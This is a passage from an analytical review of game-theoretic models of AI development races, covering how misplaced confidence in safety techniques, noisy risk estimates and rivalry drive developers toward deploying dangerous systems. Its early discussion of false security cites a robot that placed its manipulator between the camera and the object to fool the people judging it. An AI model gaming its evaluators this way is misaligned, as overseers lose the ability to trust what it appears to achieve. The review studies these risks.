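In every race described so far, both developers take part and choose only how hard to compete. A safety technique can also affect whether they deploy a system at all. Guest and colleagues, in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe a "dangerous valley problem", in which a partly safe system can be worse for society than either a very unsafe or a very safe one.

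They consider a system that would be very profitable to deploy but might cause a large-scale accident or be misused. They define alignment as how far the system acts as its developer intended. At a very low level of alignment, even a selfish developer won't deploy the system, because the developer would suffer from the catastrophe too. At a very high level, the developer deploys it and accidents are unlikely, although a malicious developer could still misuse it. At levels in between, deployment is in the developer's interest but too risky to be in society's. Alignment work that raises a system from a very low level only to this middle range makes things worse, because the developer then deploys it.

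Suppose a developer will deploy a system if the risk of catastrophe is below 10%, while society as a whole would accept only 1%. The valley is the range between 1% and 10%. A technique that cuts the system's risk from 30% to 5% moves it into the valley. The developer now deploys it, so the actual risk to society rises from zero to 5%.

Guest and colleagues assume that the developer has a reasonably accurate sense of the risk, though they note that a developer might also enter the valley unwittingly. They treat a false sense of security as a separate problem with its own causes. One cause is a system that only looks aligned. In a case they cite, a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects instead put its manipulator between the camera and the object, which fooled the people judging it. Another cause is a technique that works well on current systems but not on more capable ones.

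Combining the two problems widens the valley at the high-risk end. A developer that thinks the risk is half its true value will deploy whenever the true risk is below 20%, so the valley now runs from 1% to 20%. Suppose a technique cuts the risk from 30% to 15%. A developer with correct beliefs would still keep the system back, so the technique would do no harm, but a developer that thinks the risk has fallen to 7.5% will deploy.

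A rival with the same false estimate makes this harder to avoid. Suppose two developers have the same system and each gets 0.9 if both wait, so neither would accept a risk above 10% to deploy alone. As before, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0.5. If the true risk is 15%, deploying alone is worth only 0.85, so a developer that expects its rival to wait does better by waiting too. But if both believe the risk is 7.5%, deploying alone seems to be worth 0.925, so each deploys even if it trusts the other to wait. When both deploy, each expects 0.69 by its own estimate, while the true expected value is 0.64. Both figures are well below the 0.9 they would have had by waiting.

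Correct beliefs about safety wouldn't guarantee restraint in this example. A developer that expects its rival to deploy gets 0.43 by staying out and 0.64 by joining in, so mutual suspicion could start the race even if both know the risk is 15%. Correct beliefs do make waiting stable as long as each developer expects the other to wait, but a shared overestimate of safety removes that stability.

Guest and colleagues suggest licensing as one way to keep developers out of the valley, because a government agency would have less to gain from deployment than the developer and might weigh the risk more as society would. Licensing would then address the case where a developer understands the danger but leaves others to bear most of it. But they also say that the valley exists for anyone with influence over deployment, including regulators. A regulator that accepts only 1% risk but relies on the same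 misleading tests could approve a system whose true risk is 2% because it believes the risk is just under 1%.

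## Noisy and differing estimates, and the pull of the most optimistic developer

Developers that read the same misleading test results will tend to make the same mistake. But AI companies also run their own tests and employ people who disagree about the danger. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with AI safety. When estimates differ, one developer may overrate a technique that its rival judges correctly. Random errors in opposite directions roughly cancel out when developers only choose how hard to compete, but not when the most optimistic developer can set the pace, or start the race, by itself.

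### Developers who disagree about how hard safety is

Jensen and colleagues come closest to modelling this, with two formulas for how computing power becomes performance, p, and safety, s:

p = B · X_p^β

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power that go to performance and safety, respectively. The exponents β and α determine how quickly performance and safety grow with computing power, and B is the developer's productivity in improving performance. If θ is positive, a more capable system needs more safety work. Safety, s, is measured as the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance of avoiding it.

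Developers can disagree about A, the productivity of safety work. A developer that estimates A at 20 when it is really 10 thinks its safety budget gives it twice the odds of avoiding disaster that it actually does. It also sees less reason to spend on safety. In this model, 1% more computing power for safety raises the chance of avoiding disaster by roughly α percent times the remaining chance of disaster. With α = 0.5, a developer that thinks disaster is 20% likely expects a gain of 0.1%, while one that thinks it is 2% likely expects a gain of only 0.01%.

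Developers in this model know each other's beliefs. A regulator may not, and Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, treat those beliefs as hidden from it. Jensen and colleagues ask which of two developers should get cheaper computing power. In the case they plot, one developer correctly believes that A is 10, the other believes a higher figure, and the subsidy halves the price for one of them. If only the winner's system can cause a disaster and the overconfident developer is confident enough, subsidising the accurate one is safer. At moderate levels of overconfidence, it can be safer to subsidise the overconfident one. The first result also fails if every developer's system poses its own risk. Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving the game numerically for many combinations of parameters, and they don't claim to have proved them.

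The paper describes 10 as the true value and the second developer's belief as incorrect. This implies that its safety figures use the true A, which they must do to measure real danger, but the paper never states this explicitly.

Subsidizing the cautious developer can backfire because its rival may cut corners on safety to keep up, whereas a cautious developer that falls behind is less inclined to cut them. In a summary of the paper, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen recommends helping the cautious developer when its rival sees almost no risk, but says the right choice is unclear when their risk estimates are closer.

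The reason a developer is cautious also matters. In Jensen's blog post *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, the cautious developer has the same beliefs as its rival but considers a disaster worse for itself. In that version, where every system carries its own risk, the post finds that if one developer has to pay more for computing power, it should usually be the cautious one, because the other would respond to a higher price by sacrificing more safety. So a result about developers with different values can't simply be applied to developers with different beliefs.

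### One optimist and one accurate developer

The subsidy results compare two policies and don't show how much danger one developer's false belief creates. That danger is easier to see in the simpler race, where the chance of survival is exp(−x/S). Let true safety be 1, performance be free, and losing be worth nothing (λ = 0).

The balance of gain and loss is the same as before, except that the developers' chances of winning can now differ. Each stops at

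x = Ŝ × (the rival's chance of winning)

and at equilibrium the ratio of the two developers' chances of winning is the square root of the ratio of their estimates. The table shows what follows for several pairs of beliefs.

| Estimates of safety | Performance | Equilibrium risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1 (correct) | 0.50 each | 39.3% |
| One 1, one 2 | 0.59 and 0.83 | 51.4% |
| Both 1.5 | 0.75 each | 52.8% |
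| Both 2 | 1.00 each | 63.2% |
| One 1, one 0.5 | 0.41 and 0.29 | 30.4% |

When one of the two developers estimates double the true figure, risk rises by 12 percentage points, about half as much as when both do. Splitting the same total error evenly, so that both overestimate by 50%, raises risk slightly more.

Three things produce the 12 points. The optimist would go up to 0.78 even if its rival stayed at 0.50, and if each still won half the time, that alone would take the risk to 46.8%. But higher performance also makes the optimist win more often, so the more dangerous system is more likely to be the one that gets used, and the risk rises to 48.4%. The rest comes from the accurate developer. It responds by raising its own performance, the optimist responds in turn, and they settle at 0.59 and 0.83, with the optimist winning 59% of the time. (The split between the three depends somewhat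 on the order in which one adds them.)

The accurate developer hasn't changed its mind about the danger, but it now wins only 41% of the time, so it has less to lose by making its own system more dangerous. Although only the optimist misjudged the danger, the accurate developer still loses more. Its expected payoff falls from 0.30 to 0.23, while the optimist's true expected payoff falls from 0.30 to 0.26.

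The pull on the accurate developer is stronger if losing to a safe rival is worth something. At λ = 0.5 the optimist raises its rival's performance by about 24%, compared with 17% at λ = 0. The accurate developer can see that its rival's system is dangerous, so it expects less from losing and tries harder to win. The risk rises from 22.1% with correct beliefs to 30.6% with one optimist and 39.3% with two. The effect remains when performance has a price. At 0.1, the price used in the race with a shared overestimate, the three risks are 18.2%, 23.6% and 28.8%.

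*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides some experimental support for the accurate developer's response. Attitude to risk alone didn't explain participants' unsafe choices, which also depended on what their opponent did. However, an unsafe choice raised only the participant's own chance of a setback, so participants weren't deciding whether to endanger everyone.

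A pessimistic developer also makes its rival more cautious. If one developer thinks the technology is twice as dangerous as it really is, it holds back to 0.29, and its rival, which judges the danger accurately, eases off to 0.41. So in this race the most optimistic developer influences the risk more than its rival does, but doesn't determine it alone.

### When the most reckless developer sets the pace

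A pessimistic developer's caution doesn't moderate the risk if the danger depends only on the most extreme system that anyone builds. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe was convinced it wouldn't, while others were less sure, but they disagreed about a single fact of nature. If a bomb of a certain size would have ignited the atmosphere, it would have done so no matter who built it, and a second bomb of the same size would have added no danger.

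*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) builds a race on this idea. A catastrophe happens if any developer reaches a critical level of performance, which nobody knows, so the probability of catastrophe depends only on the highest performance that anyone chooses. Each developer's payoff is −1 if there is a catastrophe, 0 if it survives and loses, and v if it survives and wins, where v can differ between developers. If v is 0.1, a developer cares ten times as much about avoiding catastrophe as about winning, which is the same as a λ of 0.91 in the earlier race. A developer with performance x has a chance of winning equal to x^m divided by the sum of every developer's x^m. When m is high, a small lead is nearly decisive.

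In any equilibrium in pure strategies, all developers choose the same performance, even if they value winning very differently. A developer below the highest level could move up to it and win more often without adding any danger, since the leader is already running the full risk. The developers then all stay at a given level as long as none of them wants to go above it. The developer with the highest v, whom Polborn calls the most reckless player, has the strongest reason to go higher, so the others' preferences have no effect.

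He illustrates this with a probability of catastrophe that rises in proportion to performance, which can be written as x/S. With N developers, the lowest risk that any equilibrium allows is

1 / (1 + N²(1 + v/N) / ((N − 1)mv))

where v is the most reckless developer's value of winning. With two developers, v = 0.1 and m = 3, this is 6.7%. If m is 30, it is 41.7%, although both developers still care ten times more about survival than about winning. Riskier equilibria exist as well, including one in which nobody shows any restraint, because a developer gains nothing by being the only careful one. Polborn considers the safest equilibrium the natural one for players to coordinate on.

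True safety doesn't appear in the formula, so a technique that raises S leaves the risk unchanged if everyone judges it correctly, as in the earlier race when performance is free.

Polborn's players all know how likely each level of performance is to cause a catastrophe. To apply his result to differing beliefs, give them all the same v but different estimates of S. His argument for equal performance survives this change, because moving up to the leader's level adds no danger whatever anyone believes about the threshold. The temptation to go higher now differs between developers because they disagree about how much danger a further step adds. The one that sees the least added danger, which here is the one with the highest Ŝ, will go on raising performance when everyone else would stop. They all end up at the level that this developer considers acceptable, and the true risk is

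(risk in the formula) × (highest Ŝ)/S

If one of two developers believes that S is twice its true value, the risk doubles from 6.7% to 13.3%, just as it would if both believed it. In the earlier race, a single optimist raised the risk only about half as much as a shared overestimate did. Here, the accurate developer knows that the risk has doubled but can't reduce it by holding back.

How closely real AI development resembles Polborn's race depends on the kind of danger. If nobody can control any AI system beyond some level of capability, every developer faces the same threshold and his argument applies well. If catastrophes depend on flaws in particular systems, a second dangerous system adds to the danger, so a developer that holds back does some good. The result is also weaker when performance is expensive. Polborn notes that developers that value winning much less than the leader may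 then stop at a lower level of performance, although the most aggressive developer still determines the highest level.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies a race over time in which the hazard also depends only on the leading developer. The hazard is zero while the leader's capability stays below a safety threshold that advances at a steady rate, and positive once the leader is above it. In the equilibrium where firms restrain themselves, a firm that is behind always develops at full speed, and only the leader considers pausing. Both firms know the true hazard, but the model's structure suggests that if they didn't, a more optimistic follower would catch a cautious leader that paused, and could then take the lead and decide for itself when to stop. Fudenberg and Koh also find that when the hazard is low enough, racing is the only equilibrium in their main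 class of strategies. Developers that wrongly thought the hazard was that low might therefore not try to restrain each other.

### Random errors and how hard developers push

In the models discussed so far, at least one developer misjudges safety in a known direction. With noisy estimates, the errors average to zero, and a developer is as likely to overestimate the risk as to underestimate it.

In the earlier race where only the winner's system is dangerous, with S = 1, λ = 0 and free performance, each developer now gets an independent estimate of either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability, and treats it as correct. If they know each other's estimates, the risk is 22.1% when both estimates are low, 52.8% when both are high and 36.7% when they differ. The average is 37.1%, lower than the 39.3% with correct beliefs. The table compares this with other kinds of noise.

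| What the developers believe | Average risk |
|---|---|
| Both know the true value | 39.3% |
| Both get the same estimate, 0.5 or 1.5 | 37.4% |
| Independent estimates, each knows the other's | 37.1% |
| Independent estimates, neither knows the other's | 36.7% |
| Independent estimates, which they share and average | 38.4% |
| Independent estimates of 0.5 or 2, each knows the other's | 42.3% |

Noise lowers the risk here because of the shape of the survival function. If both developers move from 0.50 to 0.75, the risk rises by 13 percentage points, but if both move down to 0.25, it falls by 17, so overestimating the danger lowers the risk more than underestimating it raises it. The size of this effect depends on that function. If the chance of survival is 1 − x²/S instead, the same independent noise lowers the average risk only from 20% to 19.8%.

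The last row shows that the average risk depends on what "averages to zero" means. If a developer is equally likely to be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, its estimate is either 0.5 or 2. The average estimate is then 1.25, and the average risk rises to 42.3%. People often make errors of this kind when they estimate small probabilities, and it isn't obvious whether to call them unbiased.

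Sharing estimates makes little difference in this race. If one developer's estimate is 0.5 and the other's is 1.5, averaging them gives both developers the correct value but raises their risk from 36.7% to 39.3%, because the pessimist no longer restrains the race. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar information hazard, in which better-informed developers are less safe.

All of these effects are small compared with that of a shared bias. If both developers believe that safety is 1.5, the risk is 52.8%. When developers choose only how hard to push and only the winner's system is dangerous, whether their errors lean in one direction matters much more than how widely the errors scatter.

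In Polborn's version, by contrast, the same noise raises the average risk. With two developers, v = 0.1 and m = 3, estimates of 0.5 or 1.5 raise it from 6.7% to 8.3%, because one high estimate is enough to set the pace and there is a 75% chance that at least one developer has a high estimate. With five developers, noise raises the risk from 4.5% to 6.6%, a larger proportional increase.

The figures for five developers are lower because, in Polborn's model, extra competitors make everyone less reckless as long as v is at most 1. With more rivals, a slight increase in performance is less likely to decide who wins. That result depends on the set-up. In a later model, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts them from safety towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely if advanced AI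 arrives.

### Random errors and whether anyone deploys

Noise does the most harm when the right decision is not to deploy. For example, the lone developer deploys nothing unless its estimate of safety exceeds 5. If true safety is 4 and the developer knows it, the risk is zero. If its estimate is instead equally likely to be 2 or 6, it deploys half the time and runs a 22% risk when it does, so the average risk is 11%. The low estimate can't offset the high one, because the developer would already deploy nothing if it knew the true value.

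Adding more developers makes this worse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider N agents, any one of whom can take an action that affects everybody. Each wants to act only if the action's true value, V, is positive. Each sees V plus an independent random error and acts if the result is above zero. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the probability that at least one of them acts is

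1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose that the errors follow a normal distribution, and that the true value of deployment is one standard deviation below the break-even point. A single developer then deploys by mistake 16% of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one deploys is 58%. The developer with the highest estimate determines the outcome, and the highest of five unbiased estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations too high, so this happens even if no developer is biased or selfish. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

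Independent errors are much worse than shared ones here. If all five developers relied on one test with the same margin of error, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken deployment would stay at 16%. But independent errors are also much easier to correct. If the five acted on the average of their estimates, the chance would fall to about 1%, and a majority vote would lower it to about 3%. Pooling can't help when everyone has made the same error. Polborn mentions a hydrogen bomb test whose yield was 250% of the calculated figure because its designers had treated the isotope lithium-7 as nearly inert.

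Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone wants what is best for all, but AI companies may not. As in the dangerous valley, a company that bears only part of the danger would deploy at a lower estimate, so mistaken deployments would be even more frequent. Rivalry also gives accurate developers reason to follow once the most optimistic one starts. In the earlier example with a 15% risk, developers that know the true risk hold back only as long as they expect their rival to.

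One objection to curbing unilateral action is that much progress has come from people who acted when most of their contemporaries disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues accept that curbing it might have done harm in the past, but they reply that the successes of unilateral action may be more memorable than its failures, and that the curse may once have offset excessive deference to authority. The objection is weaker for decisions that could cause an irreversible catastrophe, because later successes can't make up for one failure.

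### Why winning should make a developer doubt its estimate

This problem is closely related to the *winner's curse* in auction theory. Suppose several companies bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them, but nobody knows how much oil it holds. Each makes its own estimate, and the company with the highest one wins. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* that every other bidder had judged the item to be worth less.

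A mild version occurs in the race with estimates of 0.5 or 1.5. When the estimates differ, the developer with the higher one wins 63% of the time. Averaged over all cases, the winner's estimate is about 7% too high, although the estimates are unbiased. The deployed system is therefore more likely to come from a developer that overrates its safety.

A rational bidder allows for this by asking what the item would be worth if its own estimate were the highest, and it bids less as a result. A developer deciding whether to deploy can reason the same way. Its decision can't stop a rival that will deploy anyway, so a developer that wants to avoid starting something harmful should focus on the case where everyone else has held back.

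In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the true value of deploying comes from a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each developer's test adds an error with the same standard deviation. A developer whose test gives +1 should expect a true value of +0.5 if it has no other information, because on average about half of the reading is error. If one rival would deploy at any reading above zero but has held back, its reading must have been negative, and the developer's expected value falls to +0.06. With two such rivals, it falls to about −0.21, and the developer shouldn't deploy.

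A developer can make this correction before it knows what its rivals will do. If all the developers reason this way, the best rule is to deploy only at readings above 0.54 when there are two of them, and above 1 when there are four. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* likewise argues that people are wrong to think the curse applies to all agents regardless of how they reason. But the correction requires a developer to know roughly how many others are making the same decision and how accurate their tests are. It also makes the developer pass up some worthwhile deployments.

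Experiments suggest that people don't correct enough. Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, explain this by assuming that players correctly predict how often others will take each action, but underestimate how much those actions reveal about what the others know. A number χ between 0 and 1 measures the error. A player behaves as though, with probability χ, the others' actions had nothing to do with their information. At χ = 0 the player is fully rational, and at χ = 1 it learns nothing from what others do.

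Their example is a used car on sale for $1,000. It is equally likely to be worthless or a good car, worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller, and only the seller knows which. A seller with a good car won't accept $1,000, so a rational buyer realises that any car on offer is worthless. A cursed buyer thinks there is a χ/2 chance that the car is good, so values it at $1,500 times χ and buys it if χ is above two thirds.

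In the deployment example, the developer with a reading of +1 makes the same kind of mistake if it sees its rival holding back and ignores what that implies about the rival's test result, even if its own test was unbiased. The evidence supports an expected value of only +0.06, but the developer still expects +0.5 if it is fully cursed, and +0.28 at χ = 0.5.

Eyster and Rabin find that any χ between 0 and 0.6 fits the experiments they analyse better than full rationality does, except in one condition of one experiment. The experiments involved auctions, trading and voting, and none tested a choice about catastrophic risk. Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Level-k Auctions*, explain the winner's curse differently, attributing it to bidders who think only a limited number of steps ahead about what others will do.

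A developer is sometimes right to ignore a rival's restraint. The rival may be short of computing power or waiting for a customer or a regulator, in which case its restraint is weak evidence about safety. But a developer that wants to deploy has an incentive to prefer these explanations, and from outside it often can't tell whether the rival was unable to deploy or had bad test results.

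## The view that competition does the damage even when beliefs are correct

A developer can fully understand the danger and race anyway, because it expects a rival to go ahead if it doesn't. If that is the main reason for recklessness, correcting developers' misjudgments of safety would leave most of the danger in place. Much of the race literature supports this view. In most of its models, developers know the risks and still take far more risk than they would if they decided together.

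### A breakthrough that everyone understands

In the safety-performance tradeoff model of Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, a curve gives the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough lets a company build the same system at a lower risk, or a more capable system at the same risk. Modeling Cooperation compares this choice to an investor's choice between risk and return. A company that uses the breakthrough to gain performance pressures its rivals to do the same, and this competition can erase the whole safety gain.

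This can happen even when every company understands the breakthrough correctly. Risk compensation doesn't require competition, as in Trammell's case of a lone developer, but Modeling Cooperation say that competition often makes it worse. They are particularly concerned about it where companies don't bear all the harm they cause and no regulator restrains them.

The model gives much less support to the idea that competition alone can make a safety technique harmful, and Modeling Cooperation think this is highly unlikely in practice. Competition between well-informed companies can therefore explain why a technique fails to help, but a rise in risk usually requires another factor, possibly misplaced confidence.

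In the simple race with free performance, suppose a safe loss is worth half as much as a safe win (λ = 0.5) and a new technique doubles true safety. If both developers kept their old performance, the risk would fall from 22.1% to 11.8%. With correct beliefs, they instead raise their performance until the risk is back at 22.1%, which cancels the reduction of about 10 percentage points even though neither has made a mistake. They would have to overestimate the new level of safety by about 57% before their error added as much risk as this increase in performance does.

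### When the size of the catastrophe drops out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the scale of the disaster may have no influence at all on when competitors deploy. In his model, two players are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a human can. The first to deploy is the leader and pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize V, of which a fraction f goes to the follower. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each player D. The expected payoffs are

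leader: (1 − f)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: fπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines. It disappears when a player compares leading with following, and leading is better whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2f)π)

A player that cared only whether deployment was worth more than nothing would need a larger prize:

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − f)π)

Tan calls the range between these two values the *suicide region*. Players in this region deploy even though they expect a loss from doing so, because they expect a larger loss if the other player deploys first.

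Suppose, for example, that the cost is 10, the catastrophe is a loss of 200, the chance of a safe system is 80%, and the follower wins none of the prize. Players then deploy once the prize exceeds 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 62.5. At a prize of 40, leading is worth −18 and following is worth −40, so players prefer to lead despite the expected loss. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, deployment would have a positive expected value only above 512.5, but players would still deploy above 12.5.

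A player that misjudges D will therefore deploy at exactly the same point as one that knows it. Misjudging π moves that point slightly, because π stays in the formula, since only a safe system yields the prize. If both players think the chance of a safe system is 90% when it is really 80%, they deploy at a prize of 11.1 instead of 12.5. At a prize of 40, they would believe deployment was worth +6 when it was really worth −18, but they would have deployed even with correct beliefs.

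The effect of a false belief is smaller still when the prize is very large. Tan assumes that the chance of a safe system rises with the time spent on safety research. If the prize is fixed at 100 times the cost of deployment, fully informed players deploy as soon as the chance of a safe system reaches 1%. Players who believe safety research works twice as fast as it really does will deploy when the true chance is about 0.5%. Their mistake raises the risk of catastrophe from 99% to about 99.5%.

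The prediction that a developer would knowingly deploy at a 99% risk of catastrophe is hard to believe. It depends on the assumption that if one developer holds back, its rival deploys at the same moment with the same chance of disaster, so waiting gives up the prize without making anyone safer. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't strike first expects to survive, and so becomes more reluctant to strike as war becomes more destructive.

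Tan's model assumes that the players decide only who deploys and that the danger is the same whoever does. This also separates it from the race in which developers choose their performance. In that race, a developer makes its own system more dangerous by pushing harder, so it weighs the added danger when choosing how hard to push, and a false estimate of safety changes that choice.

In Tan's model, danger affects the leader's decision again if the leader alone pays an extra penalty when its system is unsafe. With the numbers above, a private liability of 400, twice each player's loss from the catastrophe, raises the deployment threshold from 12.5 to 112.5, which Tan shows also maximises the two players' combined welfare. Sharing the prize has the same effect if the follower gets about 44% of it, because the players then have little to gain by going first. But liability also gives false beliefs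 more influence over the threshold. A leader that puts the chance of a safe system at 90% instead of 80% expects to pay the liability half as often, so its threshold falls from 112.5 to about 56.

Beliefs also matter if each player thinks it is more careful than its rival. Tan calls the resulting incentive a *saviour premium*. Suppose a player thinks its own system would be safe with probability 80% and its rival's with probability 75%. It believes that deploying first would cut the risk of a catastrophe, which it counts as a loss of 200, by 5 percentage points. That reduction is worth 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy for almost any prize. If both players believe they are the safer one, at least one is wrong, and a larger catastrophe makes both more eager to go first. So even in a model built to show that danger doesn't matter, overrating a technique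 can speed up the race if each developer thinks its own version works better.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms can race towards an outcome they expect to be bad. In their model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, they race even though they know that achieving AGI has a negative expected value, so telling them this wouldn't be enough to stop them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but it raises the risk of doom once AGI arrives on one side of the critical size and lowers it on the other.

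### How much of the danger rivalry explains

Gan tries to measure the damage that rivalry does. He models three laboratories during the takeoff period, which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Gan bases his calibration on a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. He presents his figures as illustrative, not as estimates of the real risk.

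Laboratories that race spend half their computing power on capabilities and face the full 75% risk. If a common rule set the same research share for all three and maximised their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the risk would be 6%. Gan attributes the gap to two incentives. Each laboratory wants to beat the others to a commercial prize, and each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, because the other two bear the rest.

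How much each incentive contributes depends on which one Gan removes first. If he first removes the contest for the prize, the risk falls to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If he first makes each laboratory count all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33%, and then removing the contest closes the remaining 39%. Neither percentage is uniquely correct, because the two incentives strengthen each other. When Gan assumes a full-speed risk of 25%, the contest accounts for 69% or 20% of the gap, depending on the order.

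The laboratories in Gan's model know how well safety research works, but his figures allow a rough calculation of how much false beliefs could add to the risk. Safety work takes a fixed 5% of computing power, so the laboratories can spend at most 95% on capabilities, where the risk is 81%. In this baseline race, even total confidence could raise the risk by only about 6 percentage points, compared with 69 points for the two incentives together.

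This gap is so wide because the three laboratories are already moving nearly as fast as they can. Gan's two-laboratory race is slower, with 11% of computing power going to capabilities and a risk of 53%. Total confidence could add 28 percentage points to that risk, and about 75 points to the risk under the common rule. Misplaced confidence can therefore do the most harm where competition is weakest, as in an industry that has managed to slow down.

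Underrating safety research can also increase the danger. Gan finds that if safety research were three quarters as productive as in the baseline, laboratories would raise capabilities spending to the 95% limit, since waiting for safety results would seem to achieve little. Laboratories that wrongly believed safety research was this unproductive would run the 81% risk. If they overrated its productivity by a quarter, they would spend about 61% on capabilities and the risk would be roughly 77%, so underrating it is the worse error in this case.

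Real progress in safety research still lowers the risk in Gan's model. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept to their old pace, but they speed up and it falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. Competition therefore offsets part of a correctly judged improvement in this model, whereas it can offset all of it in the tradeoff model. Even if the laboratories overrated the 25% improvement so much that they went to the 95% limit, the risk would be about 72%, interpolating between Gan's figures, which is still slightly below the original 75%.

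Persuading one laboratory to slow down would achieve little. If one of the three slows to the common-rule pace, the others reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk is 57%. Gan draws a similar conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit speed, so in his model each laboratory gains as much as before from going faster. He doesn't model how well audits work, or whether they would give laboratories a more accurate view of the danger.

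### Races in the laboratory

The models assume that people who know the danger will race anyway. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested a similar assumption with pairs of people. In each round, both participants chose between Safe development, which advanced them one step, and Unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

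Choosing Unsafe increased a participant's risk of a setback. Participants who always chose it reached the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment. Those who chose it half the time reached half the maximum. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

Participants chose Unsafe frequently in all three treatments, even when the maximum risk was 90%. The researchers' planned comparison of the 60% and 90% treatments found no significant difference. Risk still mattered somewhat, since behaviour differed more between the 10% treatment and the other two. After their planned tests found no significant differences, the researchers ran an exploratory analysis, in which an opponent's last move predicted a participant's next choice better than the level of risk did. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after an opponent had done so.

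Under the game's payoffs, both players do much worse when both are reckless. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the game with AI language models, sets out the full rules. The winner gets a prize of 100, which the players split if they tie, and there are smaller payments each round. Over a typical race of nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe get 59 each. If both always choose Unsafe at a maximum risk of 90%, each can expect only 6.8.

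However, only a winner or tied winner in this game faces the setback, while a loser keeps all its round payments no matter how often it chose Unsafe. Against an opponent that always chooses Unsafe, a player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe in the other eight rounds finishes just behind and keeps 16.6 for certain, more than twice the expected payoff of tying. Some of the Unsafe choices by participants who were behind may therefore have carried little risk for them, which makes the experiment weaker evidence that people ignore a danger they understand.

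Pham and colleagues ran races of two to five players with seven language model versions. Before interpreting the choices, they checked whether the models understood the game. Models could recall the rules well and still lose track of the state of the race or miscalculate expected payoffs. When the researchers supplied the correct arithmetic, some later choices changed under the same rules. The models also followed very different policies, even when their overall rates of Unsafe play were similar.

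Neither study shows what happens when players misjudge the risk, because every player in both was given the true maximum risk. The language models' arithmetic errors are the closest evidence, but they include mistakes about prizes and positions as well as risk. A direct test would give some pairs the true figure and others a figure that is too low, and compare how often they choose Unsafe. It would also need a setback that hurts both players, not only the reckless one.

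### How beliefs can decide which game the developers play

The case for treating beliefs as secondary is strongest when developers will race whatever they think the risk is. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that premise, arguing that the same race can be either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt, depending on how likely the players think a catastrophe is. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a Stag Hunt, racing is the better choice only if the other side races, so two sides that trust each other to hold back have no reason to race.

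Suppose winning is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth −1, a catastrophe is worth −9 to both, and nothing happens if nobody builds. Let q be the probability that the system that gets built causes a catastrophe. A developer that builds while its rival waits expects

(1 − q) − 9q = 1 − 10q

If both developers wait, each gets 0, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if they believe that q is at least 10%. If the rival is building, joining in gives each an even chance of winning and is worth −9q. Staying out is worth −1 − 8q, so joining in is better by 1 − q.

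| Believed risk | Gain from building if the rival waits | Gain from building if the rival builds | How sure of the rival's restraint a developer must be to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −0.50 | 0.85 | 63% |
| 12% | −0.20 | 0.88 | 81% |
| 10% | 0 | 0.90 | 100% |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.92 | waiting never pays |

Now suppose the risk is 15%, both developers know it, and they trust each other enough to wait. A safety technique then cuts the true risk to 12%, but both believe it has cut the risk to 8%. Each now expects to gain by building, no matter what the other does, so both build. The risk of catastrophe goes from zero to 12%, and each developer's true expected payoff falls from 0 to −1.08. Had they judged the technique correctly, mutual restraint would have remained an equilibrium and the risk could have stayed at zero.

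A technique that really cut the risk to 8% would also end restraint, and the risk would rise from zero to 8% even though no developer was mistaken. Competition is enough to cause harm in that case. The false belief lets a much weaker technique end restraint too, and leaves the developers with a higher risk afterwards.

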